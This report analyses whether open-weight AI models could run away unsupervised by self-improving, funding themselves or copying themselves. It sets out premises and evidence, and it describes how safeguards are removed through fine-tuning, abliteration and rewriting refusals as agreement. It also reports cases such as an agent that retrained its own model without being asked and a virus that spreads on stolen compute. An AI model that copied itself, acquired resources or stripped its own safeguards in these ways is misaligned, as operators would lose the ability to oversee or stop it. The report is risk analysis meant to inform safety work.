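# Widely available open AI models and the risk of self-improvement, resource gathering and copying without supervision

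## The concern and the argument for it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the parameters it learned in training, are public. Open release lets researchers inspect a model, lets a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and lets a small firm build on work it could never have afforded. But the maker can neither see what a downloaded copy does nor switch it off. As downloadable models become more capable, more people can run one autonomously, and some of them may stop watching it. The worry is that such a system could then improve itself, pay its own expenses or spread to new machines faster than anyone could remove it.

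### Models, agents and who can switch them off

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures the network's mistakes on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

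Fine-tuning and inference cost far less than the initial training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset, such as a collection of radiology images, to change how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the initial training for free and pays only for the compute (processing power) to run or fine-tune the model.

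A model on its own turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and a way to act. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built simple harnesses around GPT-4 and Claude. The harness sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action it could take. The model wrote its next action, and the harness executed it on a virtual machine, added the result to the running text and sent everything back for the next step. The same model can make a weak or a strong agent, depending on the harness and any fine-tuning, which is why Kinniment and colleagues warned that their agents' failures did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying models.

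A company that rents out a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can log or refuse those requests, close an account or withdraw the model, and it can still choose to release the weights later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, trace abuse to its source or roll back the release, and that a repaired version helps only where the people running the old one choose to install it. (They write for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.)

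An open-weight model can still be supervised. Someone running one on a rented server can read its logs and shut it down, and a hosting company can do the same with models its customers run. A system is unsupervised when no operator (the person or organisation running it) both watches what it does and can stop it. An owner who could stop an agent but no longer watches it is not supervising it.

### Three processes

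Discussions of "rogue AI" often run together three things that have different requirements and different weak points.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version does the next round of improvement better. The second condition is hard to meet. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment from September 2026 in which a single open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong. When the experimenters asked the agent to make it work, the agent fine-tuned the shared model and installed the new version, which would also power future instances of the agent. Nobody had told it to train anything. The agent did not earn money or spread to other machines. It changed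 itself for only one round, and getting better at an invented query language is no reason to expect a better second round. The large laboratories are closer to a real loop. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reported Anthropic's statement that AI leads about 26 per cent of its research and development work, and judged that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. There too, the company pays for the compute, and the loop does not need copies outside the company.

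Resource acquisition means that an agent obtains money, compute or accounts for its own use. The important special case is self-funding, for which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is the cost of running it over that period: inference, tools and outside services, server rental, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. One cited example of revenue is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. Earning that money required no copying or retraining. Whether the agent funded itself depends on how the $200 compares with the cost of generating the posts. An agent can also get compute by breaking into other people's machines, in which case the victims bear most of C.

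Replication means that an agent sets up a running copy of itself on another machine. Copying the files without running them is not enough. If the copy is to run its own model, the agent must transfer the weights or the new machine must download them from a public site. But the essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that are defined by a few text files and use a model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can spread by copying only those files, though each copy then depends on whoever supplies the model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports replication without income or self-improvement. A copy that starts up on a second machine is no more capable than the original and has no more money.

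The processes can also reinforce each other. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus that uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs inference on those computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect more. The virus replicates using stolen compute, so it needs no income. Combining the processes matters because each one alone leaves an obvious way to stop it. Qu and colleagues note that an agent with only one host stops running if that host is shut down, however much money it has. The same is true of an agent that improves itself on a single server, at least until it is capable enough to move elsewhere. An agent that copies itself onto rented machines without earning anything can run only until the bill is due.

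### Where the idea comes from

Of the three concerns, self-improvement was raised first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner). He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen (*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth). His argument also has a gap, because a machine that can design a better one may improve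 on itself only slightly, and each further step may take more work than the last. Good also started from a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, while the present concern is about systems well short of that.

Good did not explain why a machine would seek resources or resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) offered a reason that does not depend on malice. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. The robot would play no more games if someone switched it off, so by its own standard it should prevent that. More computing power and more copies of itself would let it play more chess, and a better learning algorithm would improve its play from then on. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning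 "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The argument is strong for systems that choose their actions by how well they serve a fixed goal. How closely an agent built on a language model resembles such a system is debatable. The question matters less for open-weight models, because an operator can instruct the agent to earn money and copy itself, which has the same effect as a drive to do so.

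In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to cover self-improvement, resource gathering and copying together. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, defined a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help: make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and notice when a strategy fails and adopt another. They left out the ability to escape from a developer because the weights might leak or be stolen, leaving nothing to escape from. A developer that releases a model's weights openly creates the same situation intentionally.

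The researchers tested four agents on twelve tasks, most of which they considered easier than ARA itself, and the agents completed only the easiest. One agent, told to trick a consenting Harvard student into giving up a password, spent its effort researching a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. They were measuring ability rather than inclination, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let it continue. The term ARA is still in use. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) used it in October 2026 and estimated that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

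### The argument, premise by premise

Put together for open-weight models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier capabilities, those of the most capable models in existence, reach open-weight models within months, at a price many people can pay.
2. Safeguards do not reliably survive release, and among many operators some will run a model unsupervised.
3. Such a system can improve itself, fund itself or copy itself.
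4. At least one of these processes can outgrow attempts to stop it.
5. No barrier now in place prevents this.

If all five hold, a runaway is possible, meaning growth that outpaces efforts to stop it until it reaches a limit nobody set on purpose. The argument does not establish when this would happen or how likely it is, and a runaway population of weak agents could be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe.

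Some people who work on open-weight risk do not count loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list because they see no substantial evidence that it is worse with open models than with closed ones, though they say they will add it if evidence turns up. Their claim is about the difference release makes, but it is still a fair challenge. Anyone who thinks openness matters here has to show where it enters the argument. In the argument above, it enters mainly through premises 1 and 2 and through the barriers that premise 5 says are missing.

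The evidence on the first premise includes dated scores for closed and open models on the same tests, and the price of the hardware that runs the open ones. A reader's comment at Redwood Research cites a British government estimate that open models lag by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks. It would count against the premise if that lag widened or if the leading open developers stopped releasing their best work. Even if neither happened, high hardware prices could defeat the premise. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which would confine the strongest ones to well-resourced groups.

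Premise 2 has a technical half and a human half. Experimenters can test the technical half directly by trying to strip the safeguards from a released model and recording how much effort it takes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), removal is relatively easy; a safeguard that withstood determined retraining would be strong evidence to the contrary. The human half depends partly on the number of operators. If each of n operators independently has a probability p of leaving a capable agent unsupervised, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With illustrative values of one in 10,000 for p and 50,000 for n, that chance is more than 99 per cent. If a model is so large that only forty organisations can run it, the same p gives less than half of one per cent.

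The best support for the third premise is a complete demonstration under realistic conditions, such as an agent that makes a profit after all costs, a copy that starts up on a defended machine, or a second round of self-improvement that beats the first. Success at the separate steps is weaker evidence because small errors accumulate over a long task. Failure is harder to interpret because it may only mean that the agent's harness was poor. A convincing negative result therefore needs many attempts by people who fine-tuned the model and tried hard to make it work.

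Whether a process outgrows attempts to stop it, as premise 4 supposes, depends on rates. According to Qu and colleagues, a population of copies grows if its spawn rate is higher than the takedown rate. It would grow, for example, if each running copy set up an average of 0.3 new ones a day and defenders removed 20 per cent of copies a day. Measuring either rate outside the laboratory would therefore be more useful than proving again that copying can happen. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to take days to double, but to have no central point where it could be shut off. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, though this objection applies much less to small models. The growth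 of self-improvement depends on how the gain from each round compares with the gain from the round before, and the growth of self-funding depends on whether income holds up once many agents offer the same work.

Premise 5 is that no reliable barrier exists, so no single observation can establish it, but one reliable barrier would refute it. Possible barriers include identity checks on bank and cloud accounts, monitoring by hosting companies, ordinary network security, and the cost of chips. To refute the premise, a barrier has to stop an agent that looks for ways around it. Qu and colleagues point out, for example, that an agent that cannot open a bank account can hold cryptocurrency, which some sellers of compute accept. The barrier also has to be in place already. One that would work if governments or companies built it would not refute the premise, though it changes what people can do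 about the conclusion.

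## How soon and how cheaply capable models reach the public

Premise 1 is that open-weight models match frontier capabilities within months and that many people can afford them. The evidence on timing is good, though the number of months depends on the test. The evidence on affordability is more mixed, because running a model, adapting one and training one from scratch differ enormously in cost.

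### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka also gives the lag at release for some earlier flagships: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no steady trend.

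Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, evens out the swings by averaging the lag over every day of a period. Its index combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months and 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those runs, a rule that is generous to open models. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months.

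Hacking ability matters more than most skills for the later premises, since an agent that can break into machines can steal compute and spread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with short tasks and with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

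Other measurements of hacking skill show a similar gap. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's separate cyber index in October 2026, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. Lyptus Research estimates the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the open model matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the open model's weights about five months after the closed model came out.

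For agents, the length of the tasks they can finish also matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trend lines to METR's measurements of task length and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. In that fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open one can.

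### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers could see the test in advance. Developers can train, deliberately or not, on the kinds of questions in public benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models that were two months old. CAISI also used its own set of tests, which it had fixed beforehand and some of which were not public. On that set, the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

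Amazon (2026) reported a similar contrast on 1 December, when it released its own open-weight model, Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on private software tasks that Amazon keeps out of training data. Amazon has an interest in preferring the private tasks, because Ergo came first among open models on them but not on DeepSWE. However, CAISI, which has no model to sell, found the same pattern.

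Amazon's private set also includes very long tasks, which are the closest in these comparisons to what an unsupervised agent would have to do. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 on them, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 72.6 but above the previous generation of closed models. GPT-5.5, from April, scored 7.3, and Claude Opus 4.8, from late May, scored 5.7. When the best models improve this quickly, a very large gap in scores can still reflect a few months of progress.

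The measured lag also depends on which tests are used and how they are weighted. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used two indexes to measure how far Kimi K3 was behind the US frontier just after the model was announced in July. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch's index estimates how hard each benchmark is and adjusts for it. Kimi K3 was good at the everyday work that the Artificial Analysis index emphasises and weaker at hard mathematics.

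A model can also be near the frontier overall but far from it in one skill. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Hacking doesn't always lag further behind than overall ability, though. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking.

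All of these figures compare open models with closed models that people outside the developer can test. Developers may have had stronger models for some time. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company released it to a limited group in April 2026. Counting from internal use would therefore lengthen the lag. This matters less for the risk in question, because the capabilities of a downloaded model don't depend on which models developers have yet to release.

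How the lag is measured matters for forecasts. The backward-looking lag measures how old the matched closed model is, not how long the public will wait for a model as capable as today's best. In July, scaling01 estimated the backward-looking lag at about five months but expected leading Chinese developers to need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview.

Most of the estimates lie between two and eight months. For long tasks unlike those in public benchmarks, five to eight months is the safer guess.

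### Running, adapting and training

To run a model at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips. The memory they take up is simple to work out:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Compressing them to 4 bits (half a byte) reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. According to Moonshot AI's technical description, *Kimi K3*, the model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot already stores at 4 bits. At exactly 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about a hundred times as much as the compressed smaller model. The chip-rental company Thunder Compute puts the actual size at 1.56 terabytes, which is higher partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each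 small block of weights.

The table shows the hardware this requires. It uses rental prices of $3 an hour for a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and $6 an hour for an Nvidia B300, which has about 288 gigabytes. Prices vary between sellers and from month to month.

| | 27-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 54 GB, or 13.5 GB compressed | 1.4–1.56 TB |
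| Hardware to run it | One 80 GB chip, or a 24 GB gaming card if compressed | One server with eight B300 chips |
| Rent for a month of continuous running | About $2,200 | About $35,000 |
| Memory to retrain every weight | About 430 GB (six 80 GB chips) | About 45 TB (twenty B300 servers) |

Many hobbyists already own a card that can run the smaller model. An eight-chip B300 server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so most owners are companies, universities and governments. Dell's page for Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists one of Dell's B300 servers as compatible. Thunder Compute writes that the model needs a cluster of several servers, which is true of older chips, since holding the weights alone would take twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Renting a B300 server for a weekend would cost about $2,300 at the assumed price, which a determined individual could pay. Renting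 one for months would be harder to afford, and in Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the cost of compute and infrastructure was the most common complaint about open models.

Kimi K3 needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests. For each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes), it uses only 104 billion of its parameters, about four times as many as the 27-billion-parameter model. Memory is the obstacle, but hosted access is cheap because a company can spread the cost of memory across many customers using the same server. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In AISI's network attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Almost anyone can afford these prices. But a host can close the account,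 so cheap hosted access supports the argument less than cheap hardware would.

Adapting a model takes more memory than running it, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for each weight. A common total is 16 bytes per parameter, which gives the last row of the table. A widely used shortcut is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model.

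The computation for fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model costs little. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, by a standard rule of thumb, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, a fairly large custom dataset, takes 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in about 70 minutes, for less than $4. Preparing the data and repeating failed attempts will usually cost more. Retraining every weight of Kimi K3 would mean renting twenty linked servers for nearly $1,000 an hour and finding people who know how to run them.

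Developers with bigger budgets can improve a model a great deal by adapting it. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning all training after the first and most expensive stage (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai reported a score of 46.2 for GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE, and Amazon measured 69.5 for GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different testers, but the jump is large. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Someone who downloads a base model could therefore still make large gains without repeating the first stage, though what Z.ai and Moonshot did cost far more than a $4 fine-tune.

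People with modest means still can't afford to train a model from scratch, though they can avoid that cost by downloading published weights. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train and that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. With the same chip at the same $3 an hour, training would cost roughly $1.1 million for gpt-oss-20b and $12 million for Kimi K2.5. The same calculation gives nearly $140 million for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its estimate for that model speculative. These figures exclude failed runs, experiments, data and salaries.

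### What keeps the lag short

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 a year from now. The cost fell even faster in one of Epoch's examples. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science test with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

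Mozilla's figure is much lower. The list price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The two numbers measure different things. A price per token leaves out the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same answer, and GPT-4's level is an old target that was already cheap to reach. Neither trend is certain to continue. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first such rise by an open-model developer.

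Small models are also improving, which brings more capability to hardware that people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. In a later example from Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026, compared with 144.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. Both scores have wide margins of error, but the Alibaba model's weights take up only 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one chip was 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on one server was 10 points below.

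A well-funded group can run a model comparable to a new closed model a few months after the closed one appears. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait closer to a year, and the model they can run then may do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks than its benchmark scores suggest.

Part of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 accepts that this contributed something but points out that outsiders don't know how much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the model's weak hacking performance to distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so data collected from its models would contain few answers to them, and a model trained on that data would gain general skills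 but not hacking skills.

If so, the effect did not last long. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. AISI still found the model comparable to the best closed models available in June. General skill at programming and long tasks probably carries over to hacking, which would make it difficult to limit hacking skill without also limiting general skill.

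Distillation explains only part of this progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai succeeded because it is very good at building models and has worked on the same line of them since 2021. Developers also publish their methods. Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights with a technical report, fast low-level code and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

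Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. This is weak evidence that the time will halve again, because three eras give only two halvings and the analysts chose the benchmarks for each era themselves. The cycle does explain why the lag might widen sharply for a while without the pattern having ended.

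### What could lengthen the lag

The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, and their developers could stop publishing them. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, according to Epoch's data. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). But the delay lasted at most two months, because Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and Epoch was ranking it as the top open-weight model on its cyber index by mid-October. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and published its weights 12 days later.

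Training costs might do more than caution to reduce the number of companies releasing open models. The Shepparton News reported that the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, and that MiniMax was planning one with 2.7 trillion. Companies that spend more on each model have more reason to charge for it. So far, though, developers of open models have kept up without spending as much as the developers of frontier models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, released 13 months later, took less than twice as many and scored 15 points higher on Epoch's index. It came within 2 points of GPT-5, which was then five months old and had taken perhaps eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

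American companies are also publishing more open-weight models. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that Ergo, Amazon's first such model, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon tuned it for its own chips, so it may be awkward to run elsewhere at first. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* describes how Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra with its training data and recipes as well as its weights, which helps competitors more than weights alone. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published open-weight models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

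Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much the Chinese developers shorten the public's wait for capable models. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had published nothing since the summer, the public would be about three months further behind than it is. If they stopped publishing now, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on every machine that has already downloaded it, and better chips and serving software would keep making it cheaper to run.

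## How a publicly available model comes to run without safeguards or supervision

Premise 2 is that safeguards do not reliably survive release and that, among many operators, some will run a capable model unsupervised. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The best-documented cases for the second involve closed models inside large, well-staffed organisations, so applying them to an unknown person running a downloaded model takes some care.

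### Why safeguards come off

A company that serves a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests and runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can leave out the filters, so only the trained refusals remain. The developer can also no longer monitor use or recall the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Taking down the official page makes a model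 harder to find, but existing copies still work.

Trained refusals are fragile because of how developers add them. A model gets most of its knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, and a much shorter later stage trains it to decline some requests. The later stage mostly changes whether the model uses its knowledge, without removing it. Someone with the weights can undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance, or by suppressing the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal, a method called abliteration. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Sometimes the weights don't need to change, because whoever runs the model also controls the text it continues from. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues got past refusals by rewriting them as agreement.

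Removing a model's safeguards makes it comply with more requests, but nothing in the procedure gives it a goal of escaping. An unmodified model will already do much of what a runaway model would need to do, such as renting a server, installing software or selling articles, if someone asks it to. Removing safeguards matters most for hacking and fraud, and therefore for agents that would run on stolen compute.

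### How common stripped models are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It counts another 8,164 repackaged versions in compressed formats that suit home computers. Both counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the repositories, and some repositories may hold the same weights.

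Repackaging makes stripped models hard to remove. At least 1,055 accounts made them and at least 1,011 repackaged them, but only about a quarter of the makers also repackaged them. Three accounts did 52 per cent of the repackaging. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs found that copies typically persist under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

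Stripping a model of its safeguards has also become easier. Until November 2025, it took some knowledge of the model's internals. Then a free tool reduced it to a single command. Makers published about 89 original stripped models a month before the tool came out and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounts for a little over half of the later output. Other methods account for the remaining 155 or so a month, which is still well above the old rate, so interest seems to have been growing anyway.

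Many of these models are far from the frontier. About 41 per cent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. But people also remove the safeguards from bigger models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) finds that abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, is "not uniformly" getting harder. Other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of the ten base models in that study, but the study checked how well the removal had worked for only five of the nine.

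### Filtering and tamper resistance

If refusal training fails because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, developers could instead filter dangerous material from the training data before the first stage. Casper and colleagues review several attempts, some of which greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons risks. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that filtering can prevent misuse more robustly, but called the techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

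The results of filtering are mixed even for biology. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it made no useful difference to gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering works when a developer removes a whole field of science, but does much less against narrow topics or general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Filtering training data would do little to prevent a runaway. The skills a runaway would need are mostly ordinary ones, like writing code, administering servers, opening accounts and dealing with customers, and few people would want a model that lacked them. Hacking is a more plausible skill to filter out, but attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. In one recent case, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot had removed hacking data.

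The other technical response is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that later attempts to retrain it for harm fail or ruin the model. So far this has held up worse than filtering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested such defences against methods that involve no fine-tuning, including abliteration. The defences initially made the models safer, but the harmful knowledge remained and simple methods could extract it. The same paper proposes also training models to resist abliteration, and reports that this reduced the success of both kinds of attack.

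It is hard to judge a promising defence of this sort because researchers have tested such defences inconsistently. *TamperBench* (2026) responded to this problem with a toolkit and used it to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Earlier papers had each chosen their own attacks, assumptions and measures, so their results could not be compared.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal take a lot of both. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss this approach. They may be right, but only one person has to remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to use the model without repeating the work. A defence would therefore have to stop the most determined person who is willing to share, which is much harder than stopping the average hobbyist.

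The first half of premise 2 therefore holds. Anyone can probably download a version of a widely used open-weight model with its refusals removed, and no method tested so far would reliably prevent the same for the next model.

### Who might launch an agent and leave it alone

An agent can end up unsupervised because someone meant it to, because someone stopped paying attention, or because the agent went beyond what its operator allowed. How often people leave agents unsupervised on purpose depends on what they want from a model of their own.

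The applications that people build with models stripped of safeguards are the best available guide to what those people want. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and security tools and document processing 16 per cent each. Most of the others were for erotic role play, fiction or coding. The researchers classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could be used for good or bad ends.

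Hobbyists are probably the largest group. They want a companion, a storyteller or an assistant that doesn't lecture them, and have little reason to want one that rents servers on its own. Firms want a model that can draw on their documents, keeps their data on site and doesn't refuse legitimate work such as security testing. Some firms make permissiveness their selling point. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards stripped out and a reported refusal rate of 2.2 per cent, and 73 repackaged copies followed. Firms have good reason to keep control of an agent that spends their money, so they are more likely to leave one unsupervised by accident than on purpose.

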